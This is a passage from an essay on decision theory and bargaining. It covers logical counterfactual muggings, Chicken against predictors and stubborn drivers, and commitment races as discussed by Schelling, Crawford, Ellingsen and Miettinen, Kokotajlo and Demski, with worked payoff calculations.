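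His first answer had been that the winner should keep everything. He argued that an agent coordinating with another can still use any knowledge they share, and both agents in Dai's story can calculate the digit. The two answers follow from the same principle and differ only in who takes part. If only the two real agents take part, they agree that the digit is odd, and the loser has nothing to offer. If the impossible pair takes part too, the four disagree about the digit and have to coordinate without using it. Counting four agents explains how cooperation would work, but it doesn't give the winner a reason to include the impossible pair. The winner would have to care about a world that can't exist, and the argument over the digit of pi had already stalled on that point.

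### How much knowledge to set aside

If an agent should honour the deal it would have made in ignorance, it needs to know how much ignorance to assume. Dai asks what deal the agent would have made if it hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. Rejecting the staples maximizer's argument also raises a question, because doing so might seem to imply that the agents shouldn't agree to swap even *before* they know the digit.

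In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) avoids that second difficulty by distinguishing deals that an agent makes from deals that it would have made. He agrees that an agent should turn itself into one that pays, provided it does so before it knows how the coin landed. But if the agent first thinks about the mugging when Omega tells it that the coin came up tails, Armstrong sees no profit in paying, and he compares the offer to insurance sold after the event. On this view, the winner of Dai's universe owes nothing, because it was already in charge when it woke up and heard about the digit at once, so it had no chance to make the deal beforehand.

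Armstrong then replaces the coin with the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. The agent could commit itself to paying before it works out the product. Armstrong thinks it should clearly do the multiplication instead, and most people would agree. But if the agent initially thinks the product is as likely as not to be 323, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on Nesov's terms, while multiplying first and refusing if the answer is 323 is worth nothing. Armstrong must therefore hold that the agent shouldn't act on such brief ignorance. That seems reasonable for a product that takes a few seconds to work out. It is harder to say why a digit that takes a computer a minute should be different, or at what point ignorance becomes serious enough to bargain from.

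Some of Dai's commenters thought the agent's choice should depend on what its creator knew when building it. One wrote that a builder who couldn't calculate the digit would have made the paperclip maximizer accept the deal. Another suggested that an AI should be unsure of whatever its programmer was unsure of. Like the successor argument, this doesn't cover Dai's hardest cases, because they involve facts that no programmer is unsure of.

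Bargaining raises a difficulty because the two agents may have different builders. Suppose the staples maximizer's builder didn't know the digit, but the paperclip maximizer's builder had looked it up. The second builder would see the deal as a certain loss of 10^10 paperclips and would write an agent that refuses. Whether the staples maximizer gets its universe would then depend on whether the other builder had looked up the digit. That may be the right answer, since a builder can't be expected to bet against what it knows, but it leaves the two sides with no shared state of ignorance to appeal to.

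One commenter went much further than Dai's story requires and asked whether Omega was needed at all. If the two agents reason alike, the paperclip maximizer should hand over control as soon as it finds that its universe is better suited to staples, even if it learns this from its own cosmological research. The commenter disliked this conclusion but suspected that the dislike was a mistake. A better reason to resist the conclusion is that setting aside more knowledge makes more deals available but leaves the agent with less information for judging them. Omega's story names the two parties and the two possible universes, and it supplies a fact to which the agent can assign even odds. Without Omega, the agent would have to decide which other universes it might have had, which of countless other agents might have been in charge of them, and how likely each combination was.

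### Two people building one AI

In Dai's own practical example, which involves no impossible agents, two people are building an AI together and have to settle what it will aim for. They don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of their goals, which Dai counts as logical facts. They could agree now on a weighted average of their goals, but the weights would probably look wrong once they learned these facts. Or they could put both goals into the AI separately and have it set the weights later, using a formal rule for dividing gains.

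Suppose, for example, that the AI will turn out to be ten times as efficient at one person's goal as at the other's, and each person is equally likely to be the favoured one. With all its resources, the AI can produce either 10 units of value for the favoured person or 1 unit for the other. If equal weights are fixed in advance, the AI maximizes the total by spending everything on the favoured goal, so each person expects 5 units. If the AI instead waits until it knows which goal is favoured, and then applies the Nash bargaining solution, it picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two people's gains. It therefore splits its resources equally, which gives the favoured person 5 units and the other 0.5, so each expects 2.75.

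Fixing the weights early is better for both in expectation, for the same reason that the paperclip and staples maximizers would have agreed to swap, but whoever turns out to be unlucky gets nothing instead of 0.5. The benefit also depends on the odds being right. If one person's goal has probability *q* of being the favoured one, that person can expect 10*q* from fixed weights and 5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) from later bargaining, so fixed weights are better for them only if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose they agree to fixed weights when they estimate *q* at 50%, but an hour's thought would have lowered the estimate to 5%. At 5%, they have given up an expected 0.725 for an expected 0.5.

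That signer has a different complaint from someone who made a fair bet and lost. Forethought draws this distinction when it weighs early deals about the future. Its example is the Russian privatisation of the 1990s, in which the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about shares, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. Their loss came more from misunderstanding what they owned than from bad luck. Waiting protects people against such mistakes but gives up the gains that depend on nobody knowing who will be lucky. Dai mentions a third option, in which the two people bargain as if they knew even less than they do. If they already know whose goal the AI will serve better, bargaining as if they didn't would lead them back to equal fixed weights, which give the favoured person 10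 instead of 5 and the other nothing instead of 0.5. The unlucky person would have no obvious reason to agree.

### Chicken against two kinds of driver

In Dai's puzzle, both agents would have agreed to the deal beforehand. In Chicken, a driver can also benefit from a policy that looks harmful to them once the facts are known, but their gain leaves the other driver worse off.

Macé and colleagues suppose that Alice may meet either the perfect predictor she faced earlier or a driver who dares regardless of her policy. They call the second type "crazy", but their definition also covers a driver who dares by mistake or because he wrongly expects Alice to swerve. "Stubborn" describes the whole group better. In real bargaining, the most likely example might be someone who refuses to accept less than they consider fair.

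The other driver moves first and Alice sees the move. If he swerves, he must be the predictor, so she dares and gets 0, her best result. If he dares, she may not know which type he is. Let *p* be her prior probability that he is the stubborn type.

If she always dares, the predictor swerves and she gets 0, as before, but she crashes into a stubborn driver and gets −10. Her expected payoff is

(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*.

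If she gives way to any driver who dares, both types dare and she gets −1 from each, so her expected payoff is −1.

Her two remaining policies, in which she swerves even for a driver who swerves, never do better than the first two. So the earlier threshold applies, and she should always dare if −10*p* is greater than −1, which means *p* is below 1/10. If *p* is 5%, daring is worth −0.5 and giving way is worth −1. If *p* is 20%, daring is worth −2, so she should give way.

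### Matching the terms

Meeting the stubborn driver corresponds to tails. If Alice follows the daring policy and meets him, she gets −10 instead of −1, so the policy leaves her 9 worse off. Meeting the predictor corresponds to heads. The same policy then gets her 0 instead of −1, so she is 1 better off. The table compares this with Nesov's mugging and Dai's puzzle.

| | Nesov's mugging | Dai's universe | Chicken |
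|---|---|---|---|
| Case where the policy costs something (probability *p*) | Coin lands tails | Digit is odd | Driver is stubborn |
| Case where the policy pays off | Coin lands heads | Digit is even | Driver is a predictor |
| What the policy requires | Hand over $100 | Hand over control | Dare against a driver who dares |
| Cost | $100 | 10^10 paperclips | 9 |
| Gain | $10,000 | 10^20 paperclips | 1 |
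| Policy is better if *p* is below | 100/101, or about 99% | about 1 − 10^−10 | 1/10 |

One formula gives all three thresholds. A policy that loses *c* with probability *p* and otherwise gains *g* is worth following when *pc* < (1 − *p*)*g*, or equivalently when *p* < *g*/(*g* + *c*).

The game also resembles a counterfactual mugging in what the agent knows when it acts. Suppose Alice's policy is always to dare, and she sees the other driver dare. She can infer that he is stubborn, because the predictor would have swerved. If she still dares, she will certainly crash, just as an agent that has seen tails will certainly lose $100 if it pays. In each case, following the policy can no longer benefit the agent, and the only argument for following it is that it was the best policy beforehand.

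The parallel with a counterfactual mugging is looser if Alice gives way to drivers who dare. Both types dare against her, so she can't infer a driver's type from his daring. She has to swerve for both types, whereas someone who refuses to pay Omega is asked to pay only on tails and goes without the reward on heads.

### Why the prior matters more in Chicken

Nesov's threshold of about 99% leaves a lot of room for error. An agent that believes the coin is fair when it actually lands tails 70% of the time still gains $2,930 on average by paying. Two people could disagree considerably about the coin and both conclude that an agent should pay.

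A threshold of 10% leaves much less room for error. One reasonable person might think that 5% of opponents are stubborn and another that 20% are, and they would reach opposite conclusions. If Alice acts on the first estimate when the second is right, her expected payoff is −2 when she could have had −1. It isn't obvious how she should form her estimate. If she treats the two types as equally likely because she has no reason to favour either, she gets 50% and always gives way. She might instead consider where her opponents come from. Macé and colleagues mention evolutionary processes that shape how potential opponents reason, and note that such a process might even produce drivers who prefer to crash. This approach is more sensible than dividing the probability equally, but her estimate could still fall on either side of 10%.

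The threshold also depends on how bad a crash is. If Alice loses *K* in a crash and 1 by giving way, then against a stubborn driver she loses *K* − 1 more with the daring policy than by giving way, and the threshold is 1/*K*. That is 50% when *K* is 2 and 1% when *K* is 100. So the worse the conflict, the surer Alice has to be that her opponent will respond to her policy.

Chicken also requires a more accurate predictor. In the mugging, paying is better as long as Omega predicts correctly slightly more than half the time. Suppose Alice knows she faces a predictor who misreads her with probability *e*. If she always dares, a misreading makes him dare and they crash, so she expects −10*e*. If she gives way, a misreading makes him swerve and she gets 0, so she expects −(1 − *e*). Daring is better only if *e* is below 1/11, so he must read her correctly about 91% of the time. Any chance that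 he is stubborn raises this requirement.

### When the other driver's type is a logical fact

So far *p* has worked like the bias of a coin. If the other driver is a program and Alice has its code, the driver's type becomes a logical question. The program takes a description of her policy and returns either "dare" or "swerve". Its output for the policy "always dare" is as fixed as a digit of pi. If Alice assigns a 5% probability to that output being "dare", it is only because she hasn't done the calculation.

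Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty aside, but it comes up naturally when programs read one another's code. FairBot, one such program, cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that FairBot and its variants distinguish only between what they have proved within a given budget and what they haven't. An agent that can't finish a proof needs some way to assign a probability to the unproved statement, and the paper offers logical induction as one way to do this. It also mentions pairings of programs whose outcomes researchers have conjectured but not proved, so a bet on one of those outcomes would be a bet on a logical coin.

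If the other program's type is fixed in advance and Alice can identify it with certainty by reading the code, she should do so before she decides. She can then dare against a predictor, who will swerve, and give way to a stubborn program. Her expected payoff is −*p*, which is −0.05 when *p* is 5%, compared with −0.5 for always daring and −1 for always giving way. This is no longer a mugging, because the predictor responds to what she would do against a *predictor*, and crashing into a stubborn program wouldn't earn her anything from him. In the game that Macé and colleagues describe, the problem arises because Alice can't tell the two types apart before she moves.

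The problem returns if the code depends on how Alice will respond to it. Suppose her opponent writes the program that will drive his car and knows that she will read it. With probability *p*, he writes one that always dares, whatever he expects of her. Otherwise he foresees her policy and writes the program that does best against it. If she swerves whenever she reads a program that always dares, he will write such a program, and she gets −1 from both kinds of opponent. If she dares whatever she reads, the opponent who foresees this writes a program that swerves, and she gets 0. The other kind still writes a program that always dares, and she gets −10. Her two policies are therefore worth −1 and −10*p*, as before, even though she reads the code.

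The opponent could also be a program, in which case Alice could work out which driver it writes by calculation alone. Suppose she does so and finds that it writes one that dares. It is then logically impossible for it to write one that swerves, just as it is impossible for an odd digit of pi to be even. Daring can now only lower her payoff by 9. If she still dares, it is because, before calculating, she thought the opponent was more than 90% likely to write a driver that swerves, and a policy of daring would have made that result good for her.

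This is a logical counterfactual mugging, so the earlier disputes apply. Nesov's doubt about branches that mathematics rules out is a reason for Alice to swerve. The predictor also has Omega's difficulty, because before it decides to swerve, it has to work out what Alice would do if she found that it dares, even though that finding would be false.

### Where the match breaks down

Unlike Omega, Alice's opponent has payoffs that matter to the problem. When she gives way to the predictor, she gets −1 and he gets 0. When she always dares, she gets 0 and he gets −1, so her gain equals his loss. In Dai's puzzle, handing over turns 10^10 of one thing into 10^20 of another, so both agents would have signed an agreement beforehand, whereas no predictor would sign one under which Alice always dares.

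The difference is larger when stubborn drivers are included. Suppose 5% of drivers are stubborn and dislike crashing as much as Alice does. By always daring, Alice raises her expected payoff from −1 to −0.5. Her opponents' average falls from 0 to −1.45, since predictors now have to swerve and stubborn drivers crash. The combined loss almost doubles, from 1 to 1.95. Updateless choice therefore makes an agent generous in Dai's puzzle and aggressive in Chicken, so an argument for it based on the mutual gains in Dai's puzzle doesn't carry over to Chicken.

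The opponent's policy also makes *p* less like the probability of a coin toss. A coin lands tails equally often whether or not people pay Omega, but how often Alice meets a stubborn driver may depend on how drivers expect people like her to behave. A driver who would otherwise have swerved for her gets −1, but he gets 0 if he can commit himself to daring where she can see it and she responds by giving way. He therefore has a reason to become stubborn, so Alice can't estimate *p* as if it had nothing to do with her. Her belief that the predictor will make the best reply is also part of her prior. Macé and colleagues describe it as her subjective model of him, whereas Nesov stipulates Omega's rule.

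Dai noticed a related difference in the comments under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. Stating the mugging with a digit of pi requires specifying how Omega works out what the agent would do in an impossible case. The paperclip and staples puzzle can be stated without this. A solution then has to work out what the staples maximizer would think of the paperclip maximizer if the digit were even and the staples maximizer were in charge. That makes Dai's puzzle better defined than the mugging, but not easier. A reply pointed out that the paperclip maximizer still has to consider that impossible case to tell whether the offer is fair.

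In Macé and colleagues' game, only Alice can choose a policy in advance, because the predictor always makes the best reply and the stubborn driver always dares. A real opponent can reason about her as she reasons about him. If he also decides to commit to daring and let the other driver respond, each driver's policy will depend on a best reply that the other won't make.

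## What a commitment race is

If two drivers in a game of chicken both plan to throw out their steering wheels, each has a reason to act first. The first to do it in plain view makes the other swerve, but if both do it before either sees what the other has done, they crash.

A commitment race is a situation in which each party gains by committing before it learns of a commitment by the other, provided the other is still free to respond, but would yield if it learned of the other's commitment first. Each party therefore has a reason to commit before it knows what the other has done, which makes it possible for both to make incompatible commitments.

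### Schelling on binding oneself

The economics of such commitments goes back to Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling starts from the fact that any price between the lowest a seller would take and the highest a buyer would pay is better for both than no sale. Each would therefore retreat from any particular demand in that range rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. Since logic alone doesn't determine a price, Schelling looks at tactics, especially giving up one's own freedom to retreat.

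In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says that $16,000 is his limit, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, and he would rather walk away, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

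The bet works only if the seller knows about it. Even then, she can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling therefore notes that such a contract may just bring another person into the bargaining.

To set such complications aside, Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides know each other's limits, the first to make an offer with these words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. He then has the two bargain by letter. An offer binds its author on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, there is no sale.

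Schelling has the seller demand $19,000 but doesn't give her lowest price. Suppose it is $15,000 and that the two would meet halfway, at $17,500, if neither signed anything. The table lists the buyer's gain first and the seller's second.

| | Seller hasn't signed | Seller has signed for $19,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer hasn't signed** | $2,500, $2,500 | $1,000, $4,000 |
| **Buyer has signed for $16,000** | $4,000, $1,000 | $0, $0 |

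This is a game of Chicken in which signing is the equivalent of daring. A buyer who knows that the seller hasn't signed should sign, but one who knows that she has should accept her price, since $1,000 is better than nothing.

It might seem that he should simply find out before he signs. Let *p* be the probability that she has already signed a letter he hasn't received. If he waits a day for the post, there is a further probability *h* that she signs in the meantime. Assume that his own letter would reach her in time to stop her from signing if she hasn't done so already. Signing now is then worth 4,000(1 − *p*) to him, while waiting is worth

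1,000*p* + (1 − *p*)[1,000*h* + 4,000(1 − *h*)].

Signing now is better if *h* is greater than *p*/(3(1 − *p*)). When *p* is 10%, a chance of about 4% that the seller will sign during the day is enough. She can reason the same way, so each has a reason to sign today because the other might sign tomorrow.

However, the more the buyer suspects that she has already signed, the more he has to lose by signing himself, and once *p* passes 75% he should wait, whatever the value of *h*. Schelling makes the general point that the possibility of simultaneous commitment deters people from committing. The race is therefore most dangerous when each side thinks the other probably hasn't committed yet but soon will.

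A bargainer can also gain by being unreachable. If the seller knows that the buyer isn't receiving mail, she knows that her letter can't stop him from signing, so she can prevent a stalemate only by holding back herself. As with the bet, being unreachable helps the buyer only if the seller knows about it.

### When both sides commit

Vincent Crawford built a formal model of these tactics in 1982. Two bargainers each demand a share at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each decides whether to hold firm or back down. Backing down carries a penalty. Each bargainer learns its own penalty only after making its demand, and decides without knowing the other's. As Dutta (2011) summarizes the result in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, disagreement can occur, and it is possible in every equilibrium if a high penalty is improbable. An equilibrium is a combination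 of strategies from which neither bargainer would gain by departing alone.

Disagreement becomes unavoidable even when bargainers can usually retreat, perhaps because an ambitious demand carries little risk for someone who will probably be able to withdraw it with little loss. Both sides therefore have reason to try one, and occasionally both find that they would lose too much by withdrawing. If each independently has a 10% chance of getting stuck, both get stuck 1% of the time.

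*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) presents a later model in which each negotiator can attempt a binding commitment at a small cost. Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly discard any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, then look at which outcomes remain. If attempts never fail, there are three: one negotiator takes everything, the other does, or there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts succeed with a probability *q* below 1, only one outcome remains, in which conflict occurs with probability *q*².

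A simplified example shows why reliability matters. Two people have $10 to divide. Each can wait or pay 10 cents to try to commit to taking all of it. If neither is committed, they split the money equally, and if only one is, that person gets all of it.

If attempts to commit never fail, a person whose opponent has committed loses 10 cents by committing too and nothing by waiting. There are therefore two equilibria in which one person commits and the other waits, but the game doesn't determine who does which. In the remaining equilibrium, each person commits with probability 98%. Committing and waiting are then both worth 10 cents on average, and the two people end in conflict about 96% of the time.

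Now suppose attempts succeed 90% of the time. The table shows what one person can expect.

| | Other person waits | Other person attempts to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| **Attempt to commit** | $9.40 | $0.85 |

Attempting is now better in both columns. If the other person's attempt fails, someone who waited gets half, while someone who also attempted may get the full $10. Someone who waits gets nothing if the other's attempt succeeds. So both attempt, and conflict follows 81% of the time. Each can expect 85 cents, compared with $5 if neither had been able to commit.

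Unlike in the race between Alice and Bob, news that the other side has attempted a commitment isn't enough to make a person give way in this model, though being sure that it had succeeded would be. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, stress the model's assumptions that negotiators can attempt commitments only before the talks begin and that attempts may fail. If the loss from backing down is instead certain and known exactly to both sides, models typically find that commitment affects who gets more but doesn't prevent a deal, according to Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*. Conflict arises in these models only if the parties can commit and are also uncertain, either about what the other has done or about whether a commitment will hold.

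Conflict needn't be permanent if commitments wear off. In the model in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), negotiators can keep making offers, and their commitments lapse at random times. They begin by committing to incompatible offers, which delays agreement until one of the commitments lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule matters too. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that if everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which commitments waste some of the gains, while under majority rule there never is. This is plausibly because a majority can leave out a member who demands too much, which isn't possible with only two parties.

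### An experiment with €12

Chlaß and Miettinen also tested commitment in a laboratory in Jena, Germany. Each of the 288 students played 16 rounds, dividing €12 with a new opponent each time. The proposer suggested a division, and the responder set the minimum she would accept. If the offer was below that minimum, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

A third of the students played this basic game, in which the proposer didn't see the minimum before making an offer. For another third, the responder could first bind herself to a minimum that the proposer saw. For the remaining third, both players could bind themselves, each without seeing the other's choice.

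If players care only about money, a responder who can commit should demand €10, which leaves the proposer no worse off than if they made no deal. Even when both can commit, the proposer should not commit. He makes his offer after any commitments are made, so he can see her demand and match it, whereas a commitment of his own might conflict with hers.

The students did neither. Responders who could commit demanded an average of about €6.45, and none demanded €10. When both sides could commit, proposers also committed, and by the last rounds almost everyone claimed €5 or €6. Commitment also made agreement more likely. By the end, the agreement rate exceeded the basic game's by about 21 percentage points when only the responder could commit, and by about 26 points when both could.

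These results count against any claim that people who can bind themselves will usually end up in conflict. They are weaker evidence about races, because everyone who could commit had to decide at a fixed point in the game, so nobody could gain by hurrying. When both students could commit, the probability of agreement also rose by about 2 percentage points a round, which suggests that they learned with practice to settle on the equal split. Parties who meet once can't learn in this way, and they may not agree on what an equal split would be.

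An earlier experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong (2024), which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, bears more directly on whether people yield. Proposers conceded more when responders' commitments were credible, but responders chose much the same commitments whether or not they first learned of the proposer's. If people often ignore the other side's commitment, a player gains less by committing early than the definition of a race assumes, and conflict can occur even when one side has had a chance to yield.

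### Kokotajlo's general statement

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the problem its general form in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems pursue their designers' intended aims. The post is about agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than philosophers usually do. Such an agent doesn't care how its present options came about. If someone has threatened it, for instance, it doesn't count the wrongness of the threat as a reason to resist.

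Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies and cowards. They will threaten someone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they will give in to a credible threat unless they have enough reputation at stake. The two traits reinforce each other, because a threat is worth making only if the target is likely to give in.

Suppose a bully can destroy something worth 100 to its target, losing 10 itself, and demands a payment of 50. If the bully first commits to carrying out the threat unless it is paid, and the target learns of this, the target pays, since losing 50 is better than losing 100. If the target first commits to never paying, and the bully learns of this, the bully makes no threat, since it would lose 10 by carrying it out and gain nothing. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, the bully loses 10 and the target loses 100. So a purely defensive commitment can be part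 of a race, and the target has as much reason to hurry as the bully does.

Kokotajlo adds that an agent commits "first" if the other agent takes its choice into account, regardless of which one commits earlier by the clock. This order is often called logical time. Each agent learns about others as it reasons, and at any stage it adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far.

The order in which agents act in logical time can differ from the order by the clock. Suppose Alice commits herself on Monday, after working out correctly that Bob will dare on Friday whatever she does. Bob has never thought about her. Alice acted first by the clock, but Bob is first in logical time because her choice depended on his but not the reverse. In the earlier game of Chicken, the perfect predictor moved before Alice but chose its move in response to her policy, so she was first in logical time.

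This makes a commitment race possible between parties who never exchange a message. It also means that a faster car or computer doesn't guarantee a win, because an agent that uses its speed to study its opponent thoroughly may end up responding to a commitment the opponent made with hardly any thought.

Kokotajlo compares commitment races to the centipede game. Two players take turns, and each can take the larger share of a pot or pass and let the pot grow. Both do better if they pass for a long time, but each wants to take the money just before the other does. If both reason backwards from the last turn, the first player takes the money immediately. Passing corresponds to learning more before committing. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more, but each has a reason to stop learning a little sooner than the others.

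He claims that the race makes agents commit sooner than would otherwise be best, though not necessarily immediately, because they balance the motive to commit early against the wish to avoid commitments they will regret. This claim is modest, and it is hard to test because he doesn't model how strong each motive is. He described his own claims as strong but "vaguely stated and weakly held". The economic models support the part about incompatible commitments, but they don't cover agents that learn about each other just by thinking.

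### Learning by thinking

In Schelling's example, a bargainer would learn of the other's commitment from a letter, which he can leave unopened. Knowledge that comes from thinking is harder to avoid. If Alice has a copy of Bob's program, she can decide not to run it. But if she asks herself what a program like his would probably do, she is already running a crude simulation of it.

She may learn something even if she thinks only about Chicken in general. Suppose she starts with a probability of 5% that Bob will dare whatever her policy is. On the payoffs used earlier, she should always dare if that probability is below 10%, so she would commit if she stopped thinking now. But she keeps thinking, and notices that a driver in Bob's position would gain by committing early, that Bob may well have noticed this, and that he may have acted on it. Her probability rises to 20%, so she decides to give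 way to a driver who dares.

Her new estimate may be more accurate. But if Bob can foresee that her reasoning will end with her giving way, he has a reason to dare that he wouldn't have had if she had committed at 5%. By her original probabilities, she would have done better to commit and stop thinking. Logical uncertainty adds to the ordinary problem of bargaining because an agent's own reasoning can lead it to a conclusion that weakens its position, even if no news or messages arrive.

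Stopping early resembles Schelling's tactic of being out of reach, and a similar condition applies. It helps Alice only if Bob's choice depends on what her thinking would lead to. If his program will dare no matter how she reasons, staying ignorant won't change what it does, and she may crash because she didn't learn that it would dare.

Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is especially strong in acausal bargaining, in which parties who can't communicate reason about one another's choices. The parties effectively observe each other's thoughts, so an agent can't gain by pretending to have committed. He also describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, because the agent will follow the policy that was best by its prior from then on. An agent that plans to do this has to decide how long to study game theory and other programs' outputs first.

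Abram Demski, one of several people whom Kokotajlo credits with describing the problem earlier, points out that an updateless agent wants to commit before everyone else, so that they have to respond to its commitments. But it also wants to know how they will respond, which requires studying them. When two such agents meet, they enter what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision", in which each tries to be the first to decide how it will decide and must also choose how to study the other without letting the results weaken its own position.

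The phrase is a slight exaggeration. A driver who knew nothing about Chicken wouldn't know that throwing out the steering wheel could help. An agent has to understand at least that others may respond to its commitment, and roughly what they stand to lose. The race gives it an incentive to stop thinking soon after that, when it knows enough to see why it should commit but may not know enough to choose a good commitment.

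### How a race differs from similar problems

A commitment race differs from an arms race in how each side responds to the other. A country that learns that its rival has built more missiles usually builds more itself, but a party that learns that the other has committed gives way. Commitments also remove options, while weapons add them. In Schelling's example, a small force of troops may be too weak to win a battle, but because it can't retreat, it commits its side to fight.

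A bluffer only pretends to have given up the option of retreating. If the other side stands firm, the bluffer can still back down and avoid the conflict. It is therefore less dangerous for both sides to bluff than for both to commit, since someone who is really committed can't back down. When agents can read one another's reasoning, bluffs stop working, and an agent that wants the advantage has to actually commit.

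Reputation can give someone a reason to resist even without a commitment. Suppose a bully demands $5 in lunch money, and a fight would be as bad for the victim as losing $50. If giving in today means paying on each of the next 100 school days, she does better to fight once, and she will still think so when the bully is standing in front of her. If the bully is leaving town tomorrow, fighting is $45 worse than paying, so she will resist only if something binds her to. Kokotajlo thinks that reputation keeps most ordinary disputes from turning into races, but may not when the stakes are very high or the parties won't meet again.

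A commitment race can happen even between players who deal with each other repeatedly. Game theorists have shown that a long series of games can have many equilibria, some much better for one player than for another, and Kokotajlo notes that players may race to lock in the one they prefer. Reputation can also make a commitment binding. Schelling describes a union that negotiates with many employers and makes sure any concession would be widely noticed. Conceding at one plant would then weaken the union at all the others, so that plant's employer knows the union has a strong reason not to concede.

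A plain coordination failure occurs when people want compatible results but don't know what the others will do. Two friends who have lost each other in a city may wait at different stations. Either would be glad to hear that the other had already chosen a station, so one phone call would solve the problem. In Chicken, each driver wants to commit to going straight and have the other hear of it and swerve. A phone call would give the drivers a chance to agree, but it would also let whoever speaks first announce that commitment.

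### Two programs whose outputs are fixed

If both drivers are programs that use no randomness, it may seem that they can't race, because each program's output is fixed before it runs. A program that takes longer to run produces its output later, but that output was fixed no later than the other program's.

Although both outputs are fixed, each program is logically uncertain about the other's output and its own while it is still computing. It has a reason to hurry if it also believes that daring would make the other program more likely to swerve, perhaps because the other is simulating it, even imperfectly. It has no such reason if it believes the two outputs are unrelated.

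Two simple programs show how one player can be first in logical time. Quick outputs "dare" immediately. Careful simulates its opponent for up to a million steps and gives the best reply to the result, or swerves if the simulation hasn't finished by then. When the two play each other, Careful's simulation outputs "dare", so Careful swerves. If someone had written Quick to swerve, Careful would have dared, but no change to Careful would have affected Quick. Quick is therefore first, even if Careful started running an hour earlier.

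Two copies of Quick crash. Two copies of Careful try to simulate each other, run out of steps, and swerve, so each gets −1/2. A programmer who expects to face Careful should therefore write Quick, which gets 0. If some opponents are Quick, the choice is the same bet as daring without seeing the other driver's move, so writing Quick is better as long as fewer than 1/19 of opponents are Quick. The outputs are fixed once the programs exist, but whoever writes them, or a program that can rewrite itself, still has a reason to settle on daring before looking at the opponent.

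The reply is convincing when one program actually runs the other, but less clearly so when the two merely reason along similar lines. In that case, Dai's doubt about what an agent would do if 1 were even also applies to what one program would have done if the other's output had been different. But the programs can end up in a crash without a correct answer to that question, because both may dare if each believes that daring will make the other swerve.

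## How two reasonable choices can end in conflict

If two drivers in a game of chicken both throw out their steering wheels and crash, it is hard to say what either of them did wrong. In discussions of commitment races, an agent makes a "naive" choice from its prior when it does whatever has the highest expected value by its present probabilities, without thinking further. This differs from the naivety of an agent that ignores how its wants will change. An agent can choose naively from its prior after years of study, and it may have good reason not to study any longer. The claim about commitment races is that two agents can each choose in this way, without an error that an onlooker could have pointed out beforehand, and still bring about the outcome they both like least.

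### Two drivers who each estimate 5%

Suppose Alice and Bob play Chicken with the same payoffs as before. Each must decide whether to commit to daring without seeing what the other does, and each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will dare. By that estimate, daring is worth

0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 0 = −0.500,

and swerving is worth

0.05 × (−1) + 0.95 × (−1/2) = −0.525.

Both commit, and both get −10.

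Daring is the better choice here if the probability is below 1/19, or about 5.3%. The threshold was 1/10 when the other driver might be a predictor, because Alice's policy could then make a driver swerve who would otherwise have dared, which gained her 1. If Bob is going to swerve anyway, she gains only 1/2 by daring.

In an equilibrium, by contrast, each driver's belief about the other is accurate. In one equilibrium, each driver dares with probability 1/19. Daring and swerving are then both worth −10/19 (about −0.526), so neither driver can gain by changing the odds. They crash with probability 1/361, which is less than 0.3%. Alice and Bob crash every time, even though their estimates are only about a quarter of a percentage point below 1/19, because a driver whose estimate is even slightly below that threshold always dares.

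The crash doesn't depend on the margin between the two options being as thin as 0.025. Drivers who estimate 1% instead of 5% expect −0.1 from daring and −0.505 from swerving, so they also dare and crash. Alice's choice also stays the same if she regards her 5% as a rough guess. If she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, her overall probability is still 5%, and daring still has the higher expected value. Her uncertainty about the figure gives her a reason to swerve only if it raises her average estimate.

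The assumption that she has good reason to stop thinking is less secure, because stopping helps her only if Bob responds to what her reasoning would lead to. If she thinks he might, she may commit early in the hope that he will give way. Bob may do the same, and then neither responds to the other. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that two updateless agents who both refuse to let their choices depend on each other's demands are back to playing Chicken simultaneously.

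DiGiovanni also distinguishes what is best *ex ante*, given an agent's uncertainty when it chooses, from what is best *ex post*, given what the other side actually does. Conflict is always wasteful ex post, since both sides would have preferred some deal, but both choices may still have been reasonable ex ante.

The remaining question is whether the estimate of 5% is reasonable. Suppose Alice and Bob come from a large population of drivers who meet at random, and more than one driver in 19 dares. Then every driver who dares because of this calculation underestimates how common daring is. So if crashes are frequent in such a population, some drivers have inaccurate beliefs. But an inaccurate belief can be reasonable, particularly if nobody has played the game before.

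### Two standards of fairness

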